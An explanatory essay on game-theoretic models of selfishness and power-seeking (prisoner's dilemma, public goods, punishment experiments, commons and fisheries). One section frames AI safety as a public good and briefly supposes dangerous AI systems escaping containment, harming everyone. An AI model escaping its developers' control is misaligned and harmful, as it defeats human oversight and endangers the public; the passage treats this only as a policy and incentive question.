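# How selfishness and power-seeking leave everyone worse off: formal models from economics and game theory

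## Selfishness, power-seeking and the meaning of "worse for everyone"

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its oldest findings is that when each person does what is best for themselves, everyone can end up with less than they could all have had. Examples include neighbours who pay too little towards a shared good, herders who overgraze a pasture, states that arm against each other, rivals who use up the value of a prize in fighting for it, and rulers who take so much that their subjects stop producing. Researchers have since applied the same models to companies and states competing to build advanced AI. One game with four numbers is enough to introduce the small vocabulary these models share.

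### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The police hold two partners in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the partner) or confess (defect). Each serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve more time than if both had stayed silent.

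The players are Ann and Ben. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. Each cell below lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Ann's best response is to defect whatever Ben does, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. If only one player switched to cooperating, that player would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by being the only one to defect.

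The equilibrium is also Pareto-dominated, which means another feasible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here, mutual cooperation is better for both players.

The waste comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. Suppose Ann and Ben are both cooperating and Ann switches to defection. She gains 2 and Ben loses 3. If Ben was already defecting, she gains 1 and he loses 4. In both cases Ben loses more than Ann gains, but Ann considers only her own gain. Their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 when one player defects, and to 2 when both do.

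According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only their own payoffs for the argument to work, and nobody has to compare Ann's 3 with Ben's 3. The players don't have to be selfish either. Two charities, each devoted to its own cause, can both end up worse off in the same way if the payoffs stand for progress on those causes. The argument does assume that the players meet only once, since players who expect to meet again may do better by cooperating.

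### Four neighbouring games

Game theorists label the four payoffs R (reward) for mutual cooperation, T (temptation) for defecting alone, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S. Assigning the same values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in other orders produces the four other games in the table, all of which except deadlock have different equilibria from the prisoner's dilemma.

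| Game | Order of payoffs | R | T | P | S | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | both defect |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | both cooperate |

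*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) used these games to classify relations between states. In the stag hunt, each hunter wants to help trap the stag if the others will, and otherwise to chase a rabbit. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. In deadlock, the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as two governments would if both wanted an arms race more than arms control. In harmony, each side does best by cooperating whatever the other does. Oye's example is the convinced free-trader, who wants open borders even when other countries close theirs.

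The list is a selection. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) counts 78 distinct games with two players, two choices each and no ties between payoffs, of which 12 are symmetric.

Cooperation fails for different reasons in different games. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) attributes the failure to greed in chicken (also called hawk-dove) and to fear that the other player will defect in the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed (T exceeds R) and fear (P exceeds S). Fear alone can prevent cooperation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and waiting alone for the stag brings 0. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to turn up or not expects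 2 from waiting for the stag, which is less than the certain 3 from the hare.

A modest change in payoffs can turn one game into another. Bruns (2018), writing on the governance of commons, described how swapping the rank of two outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and how further changes produce a game with no conflict. A fine can change the game in this way. If a player who defects against a cooperator pays a fine of 3, the temptation payoff in Ann and Ben's game drops from 5 to 2, below the reward of 3 for mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, though mutual defection remains one too. If every defector pays the fine, the payoff to mutual defection also falls, to −2, and cooperation is each player's best response whatever the other does.

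The right remedy therefore depends on which game the parties are playing, and this is easy to misjudge. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts between states that scholars use them to explain. Oye concluded from this that an analyst who sees conflict should check for deadlock before asking why the parties missed a shared gain, because there may not have been one. Writers on AI similarly disagree about which game its developers are playing.

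### Three claims in one phrase

"Worse for everyone" can carry three different claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The strongest meaning of "worse for everyone" is that every player does worse than under some feasible alternative. Ann and Ben each get 1 from mutual defection, for example, but would each get 3 from mutual cooperation. An argument of this kind can appeal to each player's own interest, but it doesn't show how they could get from one outcome to the other.

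A weaker claim is that selfishness lowers the total while someone gains. If Ann defects and Ben cooperates, they get 5 and 0, for a total of 5 instead of the 6 they would get by both cooperating. Ann gets 2 more than under mutual cooperation, so her defection isn't worse for everyone. Because mutual cooperation produces a larger total, Ben could in principle pay Ann to cooperate. If he gave her 2.5 from his payoff of 3, she would have 5.5 and he would have 0.5, which both prefer to 5 and 0. This works only if payoffs can be transferred and both keep their promises. Without such a payment, moving to the higher total makes the winner worse off. In *Cardinal Sins?*, which models spending for status, the allocation that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than the wasteful equilibrium does, much as a factory is worse off when it has to pay for polluting a river.

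The remaining claim is only about the power-holder, who ends up with less than they would have had by showing restraint. Imagine a landlord who can take half or all of a tenant's harvest of 10. A tenant who trusts the landlord to take half works the field, and each gets 5. A tenant who expects to lose everything takes a job in town that also pays 5, and the landlord gets nothing. The power to take everything leaves the landlord with 5 less, while the tenant is no worse off.

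This last outcome still counts as Pareto-dominated, because (5, 5) is better for the landlord and no worse for the tenant. So an outcome can be Pareto-dominated without every player having lost. Restraint may also have been hard to achieve, even though the landlord loses without it. Once the crop is in the barn, taking all of it gives the landlord 10, and a tenant who knows this may not believe a promise to take half.

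### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists use a ratio to measure how much a group loses. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed it as the "coordination ratio" in a conference paper about selfish users of the internet. The journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), adopted the name that had since caught on, the price of anarchy. Their ratio is the cost, such as delay, of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest cost that any arrangement could achieve. For payoffs, it is more convenient to turn the fraction over, so that a bigger number still means a bigger loss. In Ann and Ben's game, the best total divided by the equilibrium total is 6/2 = 3.

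When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy uses the worst one. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) also describes the price of stability, which uses the best one. In the stag hunt from the table above, the best total is 10 and the two equilibria have totals of 10 and 2, so the price of anarchy is 5 and the price of stability is 1. A large gap between the two numbers suggests that the players mainly need help settling on the good equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma both numbers are 3, and reassuring the players about each other's choices would not improve the outcome.

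Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate the ratio with a road example that the economist Arthur Pigou first discussed in 1920. Drivers choose between a long road that always takes one hour and a short road whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers who use it. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took the long road, they would still spend an hour, but the other half would spend only thirty minutes. The average would fall from 1 hour to 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Again, the change would leave no one worse off, but the drivers who would have to move would gain nothing from it.

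The ratio needs more care than the Pareto test because it requires payoffs that one can sensibly add up, such as money or hours, and it depends on where zero lies. If Ann and Ben each get 10 extra whatever they do, their incentives don't change, but the price of anarchy drops from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. A price of anarchy above 1 shows only that the total is lower than it could be, not who bears the loss.

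### Power as a means, and power for rank

Self-interest and power-seeking are different, though one person may show both. Self-interested players rank outcomes by their own payoffs. Ann defects because she prefers a payoff of 5 to one of 3, and she would be just as pleased with her 5 if Ben had lost nothing. Power-seeking means spending resources to gain control over others' outcomes or the rules.

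People may want that control as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which everyone in a lawless world would be better off if all disarmed. But one person who kept his weapons could then subjugate the rest. He would do better than under general disarmament, and they would do worse than when everyone was armed. Pettit calls this foul dealing, and the two-player prisoner's dilemma always has this structure. The lone defector gets 5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and the victim gets 0, less than the 1 from mutual defection. A player who wants power for what it brings has a reason to stop pursuing it once the losses exceed the gains.

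A player who wants to stand above others for its own sake may have no such reason. The standard work on this motive is about consumption. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asked readers to choose between two worlds. In one they live in a house of 4,000 square feet while others have 6,000, and in the other they have 3,000 while others have 2,000. He reported that most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house, but that most prefer four weeks of holiday where others get six to two weeks where others get one. Housing is therefore a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends heavily on what others have. Holiday time is much less positional.

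The harm arises because people care more about their rank in housing than in leisure. Each household works longer to move up in housing, but because every other household does the same, the ranking stays roughly where it was and everyone has less leisure. Frank noted that if people cared about rank equally in both, the appeal of a relatively larger house would exactly offset the penalty of relatively less leisure, and households would not be drawn into a race to work longer.

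The evidence for such preferences is reasonable, but much of it rests on what people say they would choose. In a random Swedish sample, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007, abstract quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*) found that income and cars were highly positional while leisure and car safety were not. Frank also pointed out that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. This fits his account but doesn't rule out other causes. *Assume the Positional*, a critique of Frank, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that he overstates the case for government action. The dispute is more about the size of the loss and the remedy than about whether people care about rank.

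### Why harm needs a material measure

When players care about rank, whether an outcome is "worse for everyone" depends on whether it is judged by payoffs or by the players' own preferences. Suppose a player values an outcome at their own payoff minus half of the other player's, and must choose between (10, 10) and (8, 2), with their own payoff listed first. They value the equal outcome at 10 − 5 = 5 and the unequal one at 8 − 1 = 7, so they choose (8, 2). Their payoff is 2 lower than under the equal outcome and the other player's is 8 lower, but the chooser is better off by their own valuation.

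The same preference can change which game people are in. If both players in the stag hunt from the table have it, mutual cooperation, materially worth 5 to each, is worth only 2.5. Defecting alone is worth 3, mutual defection 0.5 and cooperating alone −1.5. The order is now T > R > P > S, a prisoner's dilemma, although the material payoffs are unchanged. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2025) reports a similar effect from a different distortion. In its simulated populations, material payoffs were identical but attitudes to risk and loss differed, and some populations settled on cooperative coordination games while others settled on a prisoner's dilemma. The result comes from a model, with no human subjects, but it supports the general point that material payoffs alone do not determine how people will play.

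Predicting behaviour thus requires the payoffs as the players feel them, including envy and pride, while harm should be measured in material payoffs, which count only goods or money. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both players care only about the gap between them, so each values an outcome at their own payoff minus the other's. Their valuations always sum to zero, so any change that pleases one displeases the other, and no outcome can Pareto-dominate another. Both players would value a famine that left them with nothing the same as (10, 10). If harm were measured by these valuations, rank-seeking could never leave everyone worse off, however much it destroyed.

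A count of material payoffs must still include the material benefits of rank. Frank held that positional races stem less from envy than from the fact that many important rewards depend on relative standing. For example, a family that does not keep up with local spending on housing sends its children to below-average schools. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* he also argued that one person's positional spending imposes large and tangible economic costs on others, as well as bad feelings. The material payoff should include the school place but not the pleasure of outbidding the neighbours. The line is harder to draw for power, since control over the rules may bring a good deal of later income and safety that nobody can yet estimate.

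## Public goods and the incentive to contribute too little

The prisoner's dilemma has two players with two choices each, but neighbours who pay for a flood wall, or countries that pay for disease control, form larger groups in which each member decides how much to give. Flood walls and disease control are public goods, which means that nobody can stop others from using them and one person's use does not diminish them. Fish in the open sea are not a public good, because every catch leaves fewer for everyone else. Members of these groups can free-ride, or benefit from what others pay for while contributing nothing.

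### A game with twenty tokens

Economists study free-riding in the laboratory with a simple game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put into a joint project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. If player i gives gᵢ tokens, that player's payoff is

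20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

The table shows the payoffs when each player gives either everything or nothing.

| Number who give all 20 | Payoff to each giver | Payoff to each player who gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, losing 0.6 whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each player's best response is therefore to keep everything. In the only Nash equilibrium, all four end with 20 tokens, although each would have 32 if everyone contributed everything. The total is 80 instead of 128, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total, is 1.6.

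Players can gain from cooperating even if not everyone cooperates. If three players could bind themselves to give everything, each would get 24, 4 more than in the equilibrium, even though the fourth would give nothing and get 44.

### The efficient amount

In most real cases the first units of a public good are worth more than later ones, so the group should stop somewhere short of giving all it has. Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the efficient amount in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Because everyone benefits from the same unit, the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each member. The group should keep adding units until that sum equals the cost of the last one:

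MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

Here G is the amount of the public good, MBᵢ(G) is the most that member i would pay for one more unit, and MC(G) is what that unit costs. A member who considers only their own benefit stops contributing much earlier, where MBᵢ(G) alone equals MC(G).

Suppose four neighbours are building a flood wall. When the wall has G units, one more is worth 10 − G to each neighbour and costs 6. Each is willing to pay for more only until 10 − G = 6, so they stop at 4 units. The efficient size is 8.5 units, where the combined benefit of one more unit, 4 × (10 − G), equals its cost of 6. In the token game, one more token is always worth 1.6 to the group and costs 1, so the efficient choice is to give everything. Fehr and Gächter wrote the general condition for such a game as a < 1 < na, where a is the return to each player and n is the number of players. A player loses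 by giving because a is below 1, but the group gains because na is above 1.

### Large groups and large members

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse than small ones at providing public goods. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, it is less likely that anyone gains enough to pay for the good alone, and organising costs more. He thought large groups usually need to offer contributors a private reward or compel members to contribute.

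Whether people in larger groups have a stronger incentive to free-ride depends on the good. If a fixed benefit of 1.6 per token contributed is divided among the members, each gets 0.8 in a group of two but only 0.016 in a group of a hundred. With a pure public good, each member's benefit doesn't shrink as the group grows. If everyone gets 0.4 per token, a contributor loses 0.6 per token in a group of any size. A larger group then forgoes more by failing to cooperate, but its members have no stronger incentive to free-ride.

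Olson also described the "exploitation of the great by the small". Suppose one of the four neighbours owns a bigger house and values one more unit of wall at 14 − G. This neighbour will pay for 8 units. The other three value an eighth unit at only about 2, below its cost of 6, so they pay nothing. The owner of the bigger house gets a benefit of 80 and pays 48, for a gain of 32, while the other three each gain 48. All four are better off than with no wall, but the one who values it most gains least. The wall is also still smaller than the efficient 9.5 units.

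Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. This suggests that inequality might help a group provide public goods. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian later formalized this idea in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). They showed that a small transfer of wealth among contributors leaves the total amount provided unchanged, but a larger transfer can change who contributes and therefore the total.

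An example with ten people, each with wealth of 11, shows both effects. Each person's payoff is what they keep multiplied by the group's total contribution. Anyone who contributes gives until what they keep equals that total. In equilibrium, each person gives 1 and keeps 10, so the total is 10 and everyone's payoff is 100.

- **A small transfer.** Someone hands 0.5 to another member. The one who is now poorer gives 0.5 and the one who is now richer gives 1.5. The total is still 10, and each still keeps 10.
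- **A large transfer.** Nine people each hand 5 to the tenth, who now has 56 and gives 28. The nine keep their remaining 6 and give nothing. Their payoff is 6 × 28 = 168, and the rich member's is 28 × 28 = 784.

The large transfer makes everyone better off, including the nine people who lost almost half their wealth. The model can therefore favour concentrating wealth even when judged by the interests of those who lose it. The nine would do better still if all ten started with 11 and were bound by an agreement to give half, because each would then get 5.5 × 55 = 302.5. The case for concentration is strongest when no such agreement is possible. That case also assumes that the rich member can only consume or contribute, and can't use the money to control the others or change the rules.

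The model's account of giving is also open to doubt, because it assumes that people care about their own contributions only as additions to the total. Bernheim (1986) argued that this assumption has untenable implications. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that under this assumption the share of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows, which does not fit even the broadest facts about charity. People who also enjoy giving for its own sake need not cut their donations when someone else gives more, so a transfer to a rich donor may raise the total by less than the example suggests, or even lower it.

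### Sums, weakest links and best shots

So far each contribution has added to the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other ways contributions can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, as when water comes over the lowest stretch of a flood wall. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

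The table below compares three payoff rules for the token game. The sum rule pays each player 0.4 for each token contributed, as before. Of the other two rules, one pays each player 1.6 per token of the smallest contribution, and the other pays 1.6 per token of the largest. Under all three rules, each player gets 32 if everyone gives 20.

| Rule | Amount that counts | Payoffs if one player gives nothing and three give 20 | Equilibria without randomising |
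|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ | 44 for the one, 24 for the others | nobody gives |
| Weakest link | the smallest gᵢ | 20 for the one, 0 for the others | all give the same amount, whatever it is |
| Best shot | the largest gᵢ | 52 for the one, 32 for the others | one gives 20, the others nothing |

The weakest-link game resembles the stag hunt. Nobody gains by giving less or more than the others, so the players need confidence in one another. The best-shot game is closer to chicken, since each player would like someone else to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Many real cases fall between these extremes. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links,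 Good Shots and Other Public Good Games*, analysed "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which smaller or larger contributions, respectively, have more effect but don't alone determine the outcome.

### AI safety as a public good

Containing dangerous AI systems resembles a weakest-link good. Suppose that five developers each have a 95% chance of containing a dangerous system, and that a single escape would harm everyone. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten developers, it would be about 60%. For all five to have a 95% chance of succeeding, each would need to be about 99% reliable. If a shared flaw meant that the five could only fail together, the chance that all five succeed would instead be 95%, and if no two could fail together, it would be 75%.

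This calculation multiplies the probabilities instead of taking the lowest, so it describes something closer to a weaker-link good. Extra care by any developer helps, but it helps less when the others are careless. Raising one developer's chance by 1 percentage point adds about 0.8 points to the joint chance if the other four are at 95%, but only about 0.06 points if they are at 50%. A developer who expects rivals to be careless therefore has less reason to be careful.

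*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 analysis of frontier AI, argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and that firms will take much less care than is efficient because most of the harm would fall on others. A rule that made all of them take more care might then raise their profits as well as general welfare, by preventing an accident that would turn the public against AI. The paper also notes that good intentions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because when many altruistic developers act separately on imperfect knowledge, it becomes more likely that one of them will do something harmful by mistake.

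Other kinds of safety work fit other rules. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the general problem, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises their view that the difficulty depends partly on whether the result hinges on one actor or on a combination of several. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, matched parts of AI safety to each rule:

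- **Sum:** shared standards for assessing safety, which need many contributors and broad participation.
- **Weakest link:** basic safeguards and monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe work in one place could endangers all the others.
- **Best shot:** breakthroughs in making systems robust or in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

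The classification is useful because the remedies differ. A best-shot problem favours funding the most promising laboratories, while a weakest-link problem favours helping the least careful developer. But Blomquist and colleagues argue by analogy, for example with disease surveillance, rather than from measurements of how one developer's effort affects another's risk. One piece of work may also fall under two rules. A single team can discover a better safety technique, but if one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster, every developer has to use the technique.

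Not every part of AI safety is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, funding and skilled staff are scarce and that their owners can withhold them, whereas the resulting knowledge tends to spread. Some safety work also makes systems more capable. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for reliability that customers notice, so underfunding is more likely for work such as common testing standards, whose benefits go largely to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international research project partly because AI safety, as a public good, "may be underfunded by default".

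Olson's privileged group has a counterpart in Blomquist and colleagues' suggestion that a great power might enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone by doing so. They add that great powers acting separately could also intensify the race between them, which would undo some of the benefit. They also warn that calling safety a public good may make the leading developers less accountable, because it treats safety as everyone's responsibility.

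### Punishing free riders

If all players are selfish and know that the others are too, nobody should contribute in the token game. The option to punish free riders shouldn't change this. Punishing costs money, so a selfish player would not do it in the last round or, by backward reasoning, in any earlier one. Fehr and Gächter tested these predictions with 112 students at the University of Zurich. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied between sessions. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member of their group had given and could assign each one up to ten punishment points. Every point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

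Some students stayed in the same group of four. Others joined a new random group each round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting later if a target behaved better. The table shows the average contribution out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
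| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, the prediction that selfish people will contribute nothing is poor at the start and fairly good by the end. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 similar experiments in which people began by giving 40% to 60% of their tokens, but 73% of them gave nothing in the final round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who will give if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. If many people behave like this, contributions fall round by round, so the decline doesn't mean that everyone was selfish from the start and took time to work out the game.

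When students could punish each other, the prediction based on selfishness failed badly. In the last round, 82.5% of students in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens. Students in these groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Students who were punished after contributing fewer than 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

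Punishment reduced the earnings of both the punisher and the target, so groups at first earned less with it than without it. Groups with fixed members earned more with punishment only from the fourth round, and groups whose members changed did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, earnings were roughly 20% higher with punishment in fixed groups and 10% higher in changing ones.

### Punishing contributors

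Those participants were students in one Swiss city, and the result did not hold everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the token game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 subject pools, from Boston and Copenhagen to Athens, Muscat and Chengdu. The groups stayed the same for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. This time each punishment point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

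Many students punished people who had given at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. It was as harsh as the punishment of free riders in some pools and rare in others. Average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen without punishment, and from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston with it. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 pools, though in some of these the increase was only weakly statistically significant, and it had no significant effect in the other five. Members of pools with more antisocial punishment tended to give less, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

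Antisocial punishment is also evidence against pure selfishness, since a selfish player would not pay to hurt anyone. But it discourages giving, so contributions can end up almost as low as if everyone were selfish. Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely motive in most participant pools, because students who had received more punishment in one round tended to punish contributors more in the next. They also suggested a taste for dominance or a wish to earn more than others. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, so it shifts the gap between their earnings by 2 in the punisher's favor. A player who cares only about that gap has as much reason to punish a generous player as a free rider.

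Antisocial punishment was weaker in countries with a stronger rule of law and in countries where people more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment works better alongside effective courts and police and is not a substitute for them. A correlation across 16 groups of students can't show that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment, but it suggests that a group can't rely on members punishing one another to make them contribute.

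## Overused commons and blocked resources

People take too much from a commons, just as they contribute too little to a public good. A commons is a resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, that is hard to keep people from using and that has less left for others whenever someone takes from it.

### The cost each user ignores

Suppose several fishers share a lake, and each decides how much effort to put into fishing. If their total effort is E, each unit of effort yields a profit of 12 − E, so a fisher who puts in e units earns e × (12 − E).

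A sole owner would choose E = 6, which maximizes E × (12 − E). The rent, meaning what remains after all costs, is then 36.

If two fishers share the lake and each puts in 3 units of effort, they earn 18 each. If one of them raises his effort to 4, every unit brings in 5 instead of 6, so he earns 20 and the other earns 15. He takes account of the loss on his own first 3 units but ignores the loss on the other fisher's 3. The other fisher has the same incentive, and when both put in 4, each earns 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma if 3 and 4 are the only levels of effort they can choose, and 4 each is still the Nash equilibrium if they can choose any level.

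In general, each of n users puts in 12/(n + 1) units, and the total rent is 144n/(n + 1)².

| Users | Effort of each | Total effort | Total rent | Rent per user | Rent per user if they shared 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3.3 |

With two or more users, each ends up with less than an equal share of 36, so overuse leaves every user worse off. Giving the lake to one of eleven users would also raise the rent to 36, but the other ten would each lose the 1 they had been earning. The new owner could pay each of them slightly more than 1 and still keep nearly 26, but enclosure benefits everyone only if the owner makes those payments.

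### Gordon's fishery

The Canadian economist Howard Scott Gordon came to this problem through a 1951 survey of the fishing industry on Prince Edward Island. Landings there had not risen for years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation arose because the sea yielded no rent.

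His explanation depends on the difference between average and marginal returns. A newcomer to a fishery looks at the average return, which is what a unit of effort brings in for the person who supplies it. On the lake this is 12 − E, which stays above zero until total effort reaches 12. The fishers as a group are better served by looking at the marginal return, which is how much one more unit of effort adds to the total rent. This is 12 − 2E, which reaches zero at an effort of 6. If anyone may enter, people keep arriving until effort reaches 12 and the rent is gone.

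Gordon also wrote the argument as a small model with a fish population in it:

- P = a − bL: the population P falls as the catch L rises.
- L = cEP: the catch depends on effort and on how many fish there are.
- C = qE: each unit of effort costs q.
- R = L − C: the rent is the value of the catch minus the cost.

With a = 160, b = 10, c = 0.1 and q = 1, the model gives these results:

| | Sole owner | Open entry |
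|---|---|---|
| Effort | 3 | 15 |
| Catch | 12 | 15 |
| Fish population | 40 | 10 |
| Rent | 9 | 0 |

Open entry increases the catch by a quarter but takes five times the effort. A government that tracked only the catch might think this fishery was doing well.

Gordon proposed property rights as the remedy, and Parent and colleagues note that his argument led to individual quotas that fishers can trade. Limiting only the total catch would protect the fish but not the rent, because fishers would still race one another for a share of the catch.

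### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which asks readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets nearly all the proceeds, which Hardin put at +1. All the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so that herder bears only a fraction of −1. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out.

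If the gain of 1 and the loss of 1 are taken literally, they cancel out, and the extra animal does the group no harm. In the lake example, the loss can exceed the gain. When total effort is E, a little more effort brings the user who adds it 12 − E per unit and lowers the return on everyone's existing effort by a total of E per unit. The gain and the loss are equal at the efficient effort of 6. When eleven users have raised total effort to 11, adding more brings in 1 per unit and does damage of 11, of which the user who adds it bears only 1.

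The lake example also gives less support to Hardin's word "ruin". His herders add animals without limit because the gain from each one never shrinks, but on the lake the gain does shrink, and two users still keep 32 of the possible 36. Users lose everything only if entry is free, there are very many of them, or the stock can collapse.

William Forster Lloyd and Gordon both made the argument before Hardin. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin credited Lloyd's lectures from the 1830s but did not mention Gordon. The omission matters for policy. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's version conceptually flawed because it blames free choice in a limited world and so favours coercive rules, whereas Gordon and other economists had already studied the problem as one of property rights. Hardin did accept private property as one way out, but his main subject was population growth, and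 he wanted to end people's freedom to have as many children as they like. The herders' arithmetic can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't show how much of the cost of a child falls on people outside the family.

### Fishing a stock that regrows

Gordon's equations describe a fishery in equilibrium and leave out how the fish stock changes from one year to the next. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two parties who fish the same stock year after year, each taking account of what the other will do.

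Suppose two countries fish the same sea, with the stock measured as a fraction of what the sea would hold if nobody fished. Whatever stock they leave grows to its square root by the next season, so 0.16 becomes 0.4. Each country's payoff is the logarithm of its own catch, so a 10% larger catch adds the same amount to its payoff whether the catch is big or small. The discount factor, the weight each country gives to next season's payoff relative to this season's, is 0.8.

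Under these assumptions, a sole owner would catch 60% of the stock each season. When the countries act separately, each one's best response is to catch 60% of what the other leaves. Each then catches 37.5% of the stock, for a total of 75%.

| In the long run | Fishing as one owner | Fishing separately |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock caught each season | 60% | 75% |
| Stock at the start of a season | 0.40 | 0.25 |
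| Catch of each country | 0.12 | 0.094 |

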